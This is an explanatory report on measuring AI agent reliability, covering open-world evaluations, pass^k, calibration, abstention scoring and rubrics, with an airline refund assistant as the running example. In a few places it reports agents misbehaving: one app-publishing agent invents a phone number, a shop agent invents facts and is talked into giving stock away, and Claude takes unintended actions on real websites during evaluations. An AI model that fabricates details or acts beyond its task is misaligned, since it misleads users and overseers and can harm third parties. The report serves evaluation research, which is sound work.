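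OpenAI's choice of difficult tasks may also affect the comparison between companies. The designers selected conversations that were hard for OpenAI's own models, which could put OpenAI at a disadvantage because different conversations might be hard for a competitor's model. But as The Decoder points out, OpenAI both built the test and ran its own product on it, so it could have designed the two around the same idea of a good answer.

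Enriching a test is still useful when most candidates already handle most ordinary messages, because a representative sample will then barely separate them. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), a project that collects and reruns medical benchmarks, shortlisted eight public benchmarks and dropped four, three because the best models scored near the ceiling and one because the models' scores were too close together. That makes sense for ranking models, but a collection without everything that models do well will make them look worse than they are in ordinary use. The airline would need results for ordinary cases as well.

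The most recent run of HealthBench Professional was the collaboration's, in November 2026. All ten of the models that led its overall index scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decision-making. Their scores on safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 to 62.5, so two models with similar overall scores can differ widely in the area a hospital cares about most. However, only 32 of the 1,034 tasks in the collaboration's five benchmarks are mainly about patient communication, and only 34 are mainly about medical calculation, so a few unusual tasks could shift the medians for those two categories.

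Weighting can't make up for work that a benchmark leaves out. The collaboration could identify a country for 338 of its tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. It also found no suitable benchmark that was mainly about helping patients themselves. A clinic in Kenya could reweight the existing results and still learn little about how well an AI handles local drug supplies or referral rules. Similarly, if the airline's test contained no messages in Portuguese, reweighting the other results wouldn't give it an estimate of performance on them.

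### Testing the whole application

A representative task can still give a misleading result if the evaluator tests the language model alone instead of the whole application. The airline's passengers will use an application made up of a model, its instructions, a search tool that finds the relevant part of the refund policy, the booking system, and perhaps a filter that blocks certain replies. If the search tool finds last year's policy, even an excellent model will probably give the wrong answer.

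On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. The gap was much wider on writing and documentation, at 34.6 against 64.1, according to OpenMFM's summary. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from a better clinical tool and how much from a tool that suits the benchmark. Either way, a hospital that knew only the bare model's score would have a poor idea of what its staff would be using.

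In 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the authority set up, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested the applications as the organisations used them, rather than running a standard benchmark on the underlying models.

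The testers found that deciding what to test took much of the effort, because the risks depended heavily on context. Almost nobody had suitable test data, so people had to write realistic, adversarial and unusual cases, often with help from a language model. An airline's archive of old messages, for example, would be inadequate on its own because it doesn't record the right answer to each message and contains few of the attacks that people will devise against an AI system.

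Another lesson was to test the steps inside the application as well as its final output. If the assistant offers a voucher where the policy requires a refund, the airline can't tell from the reply alone whether the search tool found the wrong page or the model misread the right one. These faults need different fixes, so the airline's test should also score the search step. The testers came to regard automated graders as necessary at scale, provided that people design them carefully and check them against human judgement.

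These lessons come from practitioners' experience, not a controlled comparison of testing methods. The pilot also did not establish how to standardise such work. A test of one company's whole application is hard to reuse on another's because the documents, tools and rules differ. Even if airlines shared their tasks and definitions, each would still have to connect the tests to its own booking system and policy.

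### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers think that as AI agents improve, even a good sample of well-defined tasks will miss too much. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate agents' abilities.

Benchmarks overstate ability partly because developers can train on any task precise enough to be scored automatically. Some platforms are used for both training and testing, so an agent may have practised on tasks very similar to those in the test. Real work is also messier than a simulation. For example, many of the fixes that pass the automated checks in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, would not satisfy the software's maintainers.

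Benchmarks understate an agent's ability when it fails for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. The agent may run into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) or send requests faster than a website allows. Evaluators who run hundreds of tasks can't step in each time this happens, and they can't afford to spend thousands of dollars on each task to see what an agent could do with a large budget.

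The first complaint concerns what agents can do at their best, and the second concerns what they typically do. Someone who wants early warning of what agents will soon be able to do cares about the best case, and should not let a CAPTCHA hide it. The airline cares about the typical case, because a passenger gets no refund if the assistant gets stuck on a login page, even if it understood the policy. The argument that benchmarks overstate ability therefore matters more for judging reliability.

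As an alternative, Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations". Evaluators give an agent a task that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting with live services. They run one task or a handful, help the agent past incidental obstacles, and judge it mainly by studying the record of what it did. None of these features is essential on its own. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having its Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues still count this as an open-world evaluation, although the agents worked in an isolated environment.

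The closest example to the airline's assistant is a Claude agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers and real money. In an essay with the same title as the paper, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recount that the agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. A later version made a weekly profit, but Wall Street Journal journalists still talked it into giving everything away. A benchmark of polite purchase requests would probably not have revealed that weakness.

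#### The app experiment

To run such evaluations regularly, Kapoor and colleagues set up the CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the other steps than in the programming, including publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and going through a review by Apple's staff.

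Claude Opus 4.6 ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents, with a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. After two dry runs, the agent needed 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest paid for the agent to check every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent changed its method of checking and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A reader could therefore infer very little about the cost of the next app from a reported cost of $1,000 per successful app.

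The agent made two notable errors. It lost track of the credentials it had received for Apple's system, and a researcher had to help. It also invented a phone number for the review form instead of asking for a real one. The researchers intervened four other times, which they attribute to Apple's rules or to faults in their own setup. The finished app worked well apart from a sound switch that did nothing, and one of the agent's screenshots for the store had formatting errors.

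A benchmark that checked only whether Apple published the app would have recorded a complete success. The researchers found the invented phone number by reading the logs, and only in a later round of review. Similarly, an assistant that handles refunds could make the correct payment and then invent a phone number for complaints. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that evaluators should monitor agents during a run as well as read the logs afterwards.

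#### What one run can establish

The experiment shows that an agent could publish an app, which was enough for the researchers to warn Apple about automated spam four weeks before they announced the result. A single run cannot show how often an agent would succeed, because even an agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts could pass once. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run also provided no evidence about how the agent would handle a rejection.

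Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations are hard to repeat and can't rank agents properly, since one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. The internet also gradually fills with solutions and hints, so a second agent tested a year later may do better simply because it found more help. When people intervene, it is harder to tell how much of the work the agent did. The researchers recommend recording every intervention, reporting the costs and releasing the logs so that outsiders can check the account of a run, though this does not let them reproduce it.

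A later CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), shows that this method can reveal failures despite its small samples. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers on AI, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. These agents would have scored highly on a benchmark that tested each engineering step separately.

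The evidence comes from only five runs, including two pilots and a check with a different model that failed in similar ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had answered the same questions themselves, which could have made them harsher than usual. Even so, the study corrected some expert expectations. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw.

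The airline could use both methods. A stratified set of messages would let it measure how often the assistant fails and compare suppliers. Its staff could also read every step of a few complicated cases, such as that of a family stranded for three days with bookings on two airlines. If the assistant kept losing track of which passengers had already received a refund, the airline could add that type of case to the benchmark as a new stratum.

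Realistic tests can harm people outside them. Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. The company described the impact as minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

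## Measuring reliability with repeated and altered runs

A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so an airline's assistant that pays a refund correctly on Monday may get the same refund wrong on Tuesday. To measure reliability, the airline runs every task several times under the same conditions. It then changes something that shouldn't affect the result, such as the wording of the message, and runs the tasks again.

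To keep the conditions the same, the airline has to restore the booking records before each run, because the previous run may have cancelled a flight. It also has to start a new conversation with the same model version, instructions and tools, and decide which failures count. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times on each of 108 professional tasks and left out runs that failed for reasons such as exhausted credit or a crashed computing environment. Leaving out those runs is fair when comparing agents, but an outage can also leave a passenger without a refund, so the airline should also report a result that includes its own outages.

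Even without those runs, the agents were unstable. Sediqin and colleagues sorted the scores into three bands (pass, partial and fail). Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks had scores in more than one band over the five runs.

### At least one success, or success every time

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of their runs over 100 tasks. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on each run of every task.

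Pass@k is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all k. Together they distinguish a steady agent, which solves the same 80% of tasks in every run, from an erratic one, which has an independent 80% chance of solving any task in each run. With five runs per task, the steady agent gets 0.80 on both measures. The erratic agent gets a pass@5 of almost 1 (1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997) but a pass^5 of only 0.33 (0.8⁵).

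Pass@k comes from tests of code generation. It suits that task because a programmer can generate five versions, run the unit tests and keep one that works. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers. It is the relevant measure for an airline's assistant because the airline can't make several attempts at a customer's refund and keep only the correct one.

An evaluator who has more than k runs of a task can use all of them. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents in simulations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Its pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%,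 while its pass@8 is 100%.

This estimate is right on average over many tasks, but it can be far off for a single task. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, its chance of eight successes in a row would be 17%, not the estimated 2.2%. *AgentWorld* also interprets pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which is true only if all eight bring the same task. If five passengers bring tasks drawn at random, the chance that all five get the right result is 33% with either agent. The steady agent is still easier to work with, because its failures are predictable.

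To find the predictable failures, an evaluator has to report the result for each task as well as the overall score. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) groups tasks by whether an agent solves them every time, sometimes or never. It then compares the number of successes on each task before and after a change to the agent, which can show an improvement from one success to two even when pass^k stays at zero.

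Five runs can still miss rare failures. An agent that fails on a task 5% of the time has a 77% chance of succeeding in all five runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. The airline could test the agent five times on simple questions and fifty times on large refunds.

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI test of medical conversations that preceded HealthBench Professional, awards points instead of a pass or a fail. It measures reliability with "worst-at-k", which takes the lowest score among k answers to the same conversation and averages these lowest scores over all conversations. The score of o3, the best model tested, was about a third lower for the worst of 16 answers than for a single answer. Some of this drop may come from grading errors, because the lowest of 16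 scores is more likely to be one that the grader set too low.

### Consistency of outcomes, paths and costs

Rabanser and colleagues developed the most complete set of reliability measures. It has twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, and four of them measure consistency.

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1.00 and the erratic agent 0.36 (0.6²).

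However, the airline doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the share of successes it observes, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. For example, five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, so even an agent that succeeds half the time will score above zero. With K runs per task, the expected score is the true score plus (1 − true score)/K. For the erratic agent, that is 0.36 + 0.64/5, or about 0.49. With 50 runs per task, it would be about 0.37.

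| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| True outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Expected score from five runs per task | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The formula in an earlier version of the paper gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Four readers noticed the problem, and the team corrected it in the final version, according to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results as part of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The corrected formula describes the runs that took place and does not estimate how the agent would behave in others.

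That is reasonable for summarising an experiment, but a buyer cares about future runs. The buyer can remove the bias by calculating (K × reported score − 1)/(K − 1), which turns 0.488 back into 0.36. The correction doesn't change the ranking of agents that had the same number of runs, but without it a score from five runs isn't comparable with a score from fifty.

Two further metrics compare the paths that an agent takes in different runs. The first compares the mix of actions, such as database searches and messages. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs. The divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The second metric compares the order of actions. For each pair of runs, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and divides by the length of the longer sequence. It then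 subtracts the average from 1.

Suppose the assistant looks up the booking, reads the policy, pays the refund and writes to the passenger. In another run, it reads the policy before looking up the booking. The mixture of actions is identical, so that metric is 1. Turning one order into the other takes two substitutions in a sequence of four, so the order metric is 0.5. An auditor checking a thousand logs might notice the difference, though the passenger wouldn't.

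The last consistency metric covers the use of resources such as money, time and calls to other software. For each resource, it divides the standard deviation over runs by the mean. It then averages these ratios and raises e to the power of minus that average. If money is the only resource and five runs cost 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20 cents, the mean is 12 cents, the standard deviation is 4 cents and the score is e^(−0.33), or 0.72.

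The overall consistency score weights outcomes, paths and resources equally. Two-thirds of it therefore doesn't depend on whether the passenger got the right refund, so the airline should look at outcome consistency separately.

### Faults, new formats and different wording

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues change one condition and divide the agent's accuracy under that change by its ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If the assistant handles 80% of messages correctly in ordinary conditions and 72% when passengers phrase them differently, its robustness to wording is 0.90. They make three kinds of change:

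- Faults: each call to a tool has a 20% chance of a simulated failure, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests.
- Environment: the tools return the same information in another format. For example, a departure at 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber".
- Wording: GPT-4o writes five versions of each request with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.

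The fault test is milder than its 20% fault rate implies. A failed call gets up to three recovery attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only 10.5% of faults are permanent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In the published pseudocode, the program around the tool makes these attempts without the agent. If the experiment ran that way, the agent had to cope with a permanent fault in only about 2% of its calls.

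The wording test works only if the new versions mean the same as the original, and they don't always. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names France and Paris, so the agent can skip the first two steps. In another example, from a stronger setting that the main results didn't use, a passenger's three checked bags become three bags, which could change the fare. People should therefore read the rewritten messages before the airline uses them, especially any detail that a refund depends on.

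A ratio can also give weak agents high scores. An agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks both before and after the change gets a perfect robustness score.

In practice, several things often go wrong at once, as when a passenger writes in fragments from a phone while the booking system is timing out. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests such combinations by measuring how success varies with three quantities together: the number of repeated runs, the size of the change to the task, and the rate of faults. An agent passes an altered task if it leaves the system in the right final state, whatever words it uses. The tests included Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the method is more useful than the scores.

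### Whether the agent knows when it is wrong

An agent can pass cases to staff if it recognises when it has probably made a mistake. To test whether it does, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent at the end of each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. They calculate three metrics from the answers.

Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches actual success. The evaluator groups the runs by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, and the calibration metric is 1 minus this error.

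Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The metric is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. An agent gets its best expected score by stating its true probability of success.

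Suppose two assistants each handle 80 of 100 conversations correctly. One reports 80% confidence every time, while the other reports 90% after each success and 30% after each failure.

| | Always 80% | 90% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 (counting ties as half) | 1.00 |
| Brier metric | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The assistant that always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which conversations staff should check. The other is badly calibrated, yet the airline could catch all the mistakes by sending every conversation marked 30% to staff. The airline would have to find the right cutoff from test results, because its specification requires the assistant to refer any case with more than a 3.3% chance of error, and an assistant that never reports more than 90% confidence would refer every case.

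Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier metric as their overall predictability score. The disadvantage is that this score rises with accuracy, even if the agent is no better at spotting its mistakes. For example, an agent that always states its average success rate as its confidence would score 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.95 at 95% accuracy.

The timing of the question also matters, because the assistant has already paid the refund by the end of the task. An airline that wants to prevent wrong payments has to ask before the payment and test the answers it gets then.

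### How bad the failures are

Two metrics cover safety, in the narrow sense of limiting the damage from failures. The first, compliance, is the share of tasks in which the agent follows every rule on a list. For τ-bench, the rules include verifying the customer's identity, charging and refunding the correct amounts, making only changes the customer authorised, and resisting pressure to bend the policy. An agent can break a rule without doing visible harm, for example by skipping the identity check for someone who is the real customer.

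Harm severity covers only the tasks with a violation. Each task gets the weight of its worst violation (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), and the metric is 1 minus the average weight. The combined safety score is 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight). GPT-4o identifies and rates the violations, so the scores are only as accurate as its judgments.

The weights are too lenient for an airline. The grader's instructions class exposure of personal data as "high" severity, with 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the metric converts scores in that range to medium, with a weight of 0.5. An assistant that handled 10,000 conversations a month, revealed a passenger's details in 100 of them and broke no other rule would have a safety score of 0.995.

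Because an average can conceal rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. They recommend treating safety as a separate, hard constraint. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* doesn't combine the metrics at all, and recommends that organisations set a minimum acceptable result for each before the runs begin. This better suits the airline's specification, which sets strict limits on some failures.

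### What the tests found in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic this way, all released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because of faulty answer keys and similar errors. Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Results still varied between runs because of effects such as rounding differences when a server handles many requests at once.

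The findings differed considerably from one dimension to another:

- Consistency was low, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. They tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order. Costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Robustness to faults and changed formats was close to the maximum for most models. Robustness to wording varied much more, so some models coped better with a broken tool than with a rephrased request.
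- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, above all in Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell in some of the newest models.
- Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally more reliable than other models, but by less than one would expect from their lead in accuracy. Costs were less predictable on harder GAIA tasks, partly because Google's and many of Anthropic's models took far more actions on them.

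The tracker gives separate results for each model. The selection below comes from its pages on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Google's models, and from its page on GAIA.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
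| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, failed on about four runs in five, but its consistency was close to that of much better models because it mostly failed on the same tasks. Outcome consistency therefore means little without accuracy or pass^k. GPT-5.5 was 19 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench but only slightly more consistent, and it was far less consistent on GAIA, so neither benchmark would have predicted the result on the other.

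Calibration and discrimination need separate scores because one can improve while the other gets worse. Between versions 2.5 and 3.5 of Google's Flash models, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence matched its overall success rate more closely but was a less reliable guide to which tasks it had completed correctly.

The main conclusion, that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, needs some caution because the reliability scale leaves little room for improvement. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate agent on the Princeton HAL tracker succeeds on only 16.7% of runs but has a reliability score of 0.69, while the highest score of any agent is 0.87. Robustness, one of the score's three components, was also near its maximum to begin with. The results for outcome consistency and discrimination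 are better evidence of slow progress than the combined score.

The study has other limits. With 26 tasks, one task changes the accuracy on τ-bench by almost four points, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little. The study used only one agent program for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. The customers in τ-bench are also simulated, so some of the variation between runs may come from the customer. Although Rabanser and colleagues describe GAIA as open-ended, each of its questions has a single correct answer. Agents can reach that answer in different ways, but the study provides little evidence about work in which many different results would be acceptable.

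The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that this encourages developers to build models that bluff, and proposes penalising wrong answers.

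A confidence threshold, t, sets the penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The instructions should state the threshold, because the model can't work out whether to answer without it.

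The airline's limit of a 3.3% chance of error means a confidence threshold of 96.7%, which corresponds to a penalty of 29 points for each wrong decision. Suppose a bold assistant settles all 100 cases and gets 80 right, while a cautious one settles 50, all correctly, and refers the rest. With a penalty of 1 point, the bold assistant scores 60 and the cautious one 50. With a penalty of 29, the bold assistant's score falls to −500, while the cautious one's remains 50.

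Some benchmarks already score abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 factual questions and deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which implies that a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. When it came out, only three models scored above zero, and the best got 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, such as those that rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Among the models tested, extra training in reasoning worsened abstention by an average of 24%. Both results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

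For an agent, abstaining means stopping or changing course partway through a job, which a quiz doesn't test. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests this with analytical tasks in groups called "A-go", "B-divert" and "C-stop", and counts a task towards pass^3 only if the agent makes every decision correctly in all three attempts. On the "B-divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 0.111. The failures recurred on repeated attempts at the same tasks, so bad luck doesn't explain them. On the "C-stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it either succeeded in all three attempts at a task or failed in all three. The "B-divert" results are the worrying ones for the airline, because handing a conversation to staff halfway through is closer to changing course than to refusing at the outset.

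### Whether better models make these tests unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a good enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete certainty, but they reply that current models are far from this point on realistic tasks, and that developers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve.

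For outcome consistency, the strength of the objection depends on the agent's average success rate. If that rate is a, the agent's true outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At a success rate of 80%, it can be anywhere from 0.36 (the erratic agent) to 1 (the steady agent). The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Measuring outcome consistency separately is therefore very informative for an agent at 80% but adds little for one at 99%.

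The same reasoning doesn't apply to robustness, because an agent could succeed on 99% of neatly written messages but only half of those with typos. It doesn't apply to discrimination either. Staff have little reason to check the work of an assistant that fails once in 100 conversations, so it matters more that the assistant can flag the conversation they should check.

The research organisation METR has produced evidence that AI agents' success at a demanding standard can lag behind their success at a lenient one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. They fitted a curve to show how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's predicted chance of success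 is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined in the same way and is always shorter.

The required success rate can change which model looks better. In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80%, the order was reversed, with 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 32 minutes for Codex-Max, though this difference is small enough to be chance. Opus 4.5's success rate fell more gradually with task length, so it did better on long tasks but failed more often on short ones. Newer models have much longer horizons, but the gap between the 50% and 80% figures is a reason not to read a 50% horizon as the length of job that a company can safely delegate.

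An airline would want a time horizon at a 99% success rate or higher, which these data can't provide. Extending the two fitted curves to 99% gives about 7 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 45 seconds for Codex-Max, but these aren't credible measurements, because a few badly specified tasks would determine the result at that level. A time horizon is also an average over tasks of similar length. At the 50% point, an agent might always succeed on half the tasks and never on the rest, or it might have an even chance on each. Only repeated runs of the same tasks would show which.

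### When variety is welcome

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for advertising campaign ideas doesn't want the same ten every time. An agent that varies its approach may also find a better one, or get past an obstacle that would stop an agent with a fixed routine. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest leaving out or reinterpreting any metric that conflicts with the user's purpose.

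The objection is strong against the metrics that compare paths, but it hardly affects outcome consistency, which depends on whether each run succeeded. Two completely different sets of campaign ideas can both succeed. A user who values variety can measure it separately, for example by counting the ideas in the second set that were not in the first, and still expect every set to be usable.

The airline can make the same distinction within a single reply. Two passengers with the same cancelled flight may get differently worded apologies and hear about the hotel and the refund in a different order, but the refund amount and the list of options should be the same for both.

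## Scoring answers that have no single correct form

To score its assistant's replies, the airline needs a method that accepts many wordings but only the correct refund. Evaluators mainly use six:

| Method | What it needs | Where it fits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the end state | Records that a program can read | Refunds, bookings, working code | Anything the assistant wrote or promised |
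| Comparison with a reference answer | One good answer for each task | Questions with one right answer in many wordings | Good answers that take another route |
| Claim-by-claim fact checking | A trusted source | Policy explanations, summaries, research reports | Omissions, tone, usefulness |
| Preference votes | Two answers and someone to choose between them | Ranking systems by overall quality | Whether either answer was good enough |
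| Expert comparison with human work | Finished work by professionals | Deciding whether a system could take over a job | Why one piece of work was better |
| Rubric | Written criteria for each task | Replies that must get several things right | Qualities that nobody wrote down |

The airline can mix these methods and should use a program for whatever a program can check, such as the refund. A program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time, but one that checks the refund would miss a written promise of another €600 next week.

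Programs can check some of the text too. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on summarising medical research, a program compares the sources an agent cites with those it retrieved, and deducts six points for an invented source.

Scoring an answer by comparing it with a reference answer is hard. In *SoK*, Nagl (2026) reviewed methods of grading legal answers written by students and by AI. Experts' scores for legal summaries correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference. In a test of case-law analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

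A language model that compares meanings handles different wordings better, but a single reference answer still shows only one way to reach a result. In BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases that Nagl helped build, the automated grader differed most from human graders on presentation and on results reached by reasoning different from the reference answer's.

Fact checking avoids this problem because it starts from the reply. The grader splits the reply into claims and checks each against the policy or the booking record, so a reply with seven supported claims out of eight scores 87.5%. However, a reply that said only "We have cancelled your flight" would score 100% if the booking record confirmed it, and an invented €600 payment would lower the score no more than a wrong gate number.

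Preference votes need no reference answer or source. People compare two answers and choose the better one, and many such choices produce a ranking. The airline can use this to find out which of two suppliers writes better replies, but both may be unacceptable. It also can't expect passengers to notice when the more pleasant reply misstates the policy.

Experts can also compare the assistant's work with that of the airline's own staff, which would give direct evidence on whether staff still need to approve refunds. GDPval used this method for 44 occupations. The result depends on how good the human work is and on how evaluators score it. Physicians without AI help scored only 0.13 out of 1 on HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based medical test, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the benchmark. Physicians who could consult models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the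 same as the models alone. The unaided physicians may have given poor advice, but a rubric may also favour thorough answers that a busy doctor wouldn't type.

### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric breaks a good answer down into criteria that a grader can judge one at a time. Someone who knows the work should write or at least approve the criteria. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two people draft each rubric independently and a senior reviewer merge the drafts. The writers worked from the instruction alone so that the answers couldn't influence the criteria.

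Their rubrics have two to ten yes-or-no items, each testing one thing. Some items cover requirements that the instruction only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

Scoring criteria need to be specific, because graders may interpret vague ones differently or fall back on a general impression, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes in its account of earlier research on assessment. For example, "Handles the luggage well" is too vague and could be replaced with "Tells the passenger where to collect the suitcase tonight".

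Points reflect how much each criterion matters, and negative points penalise things that an answer should not contain. HealthBench and many later benchmarks use this formula:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total of the positive points

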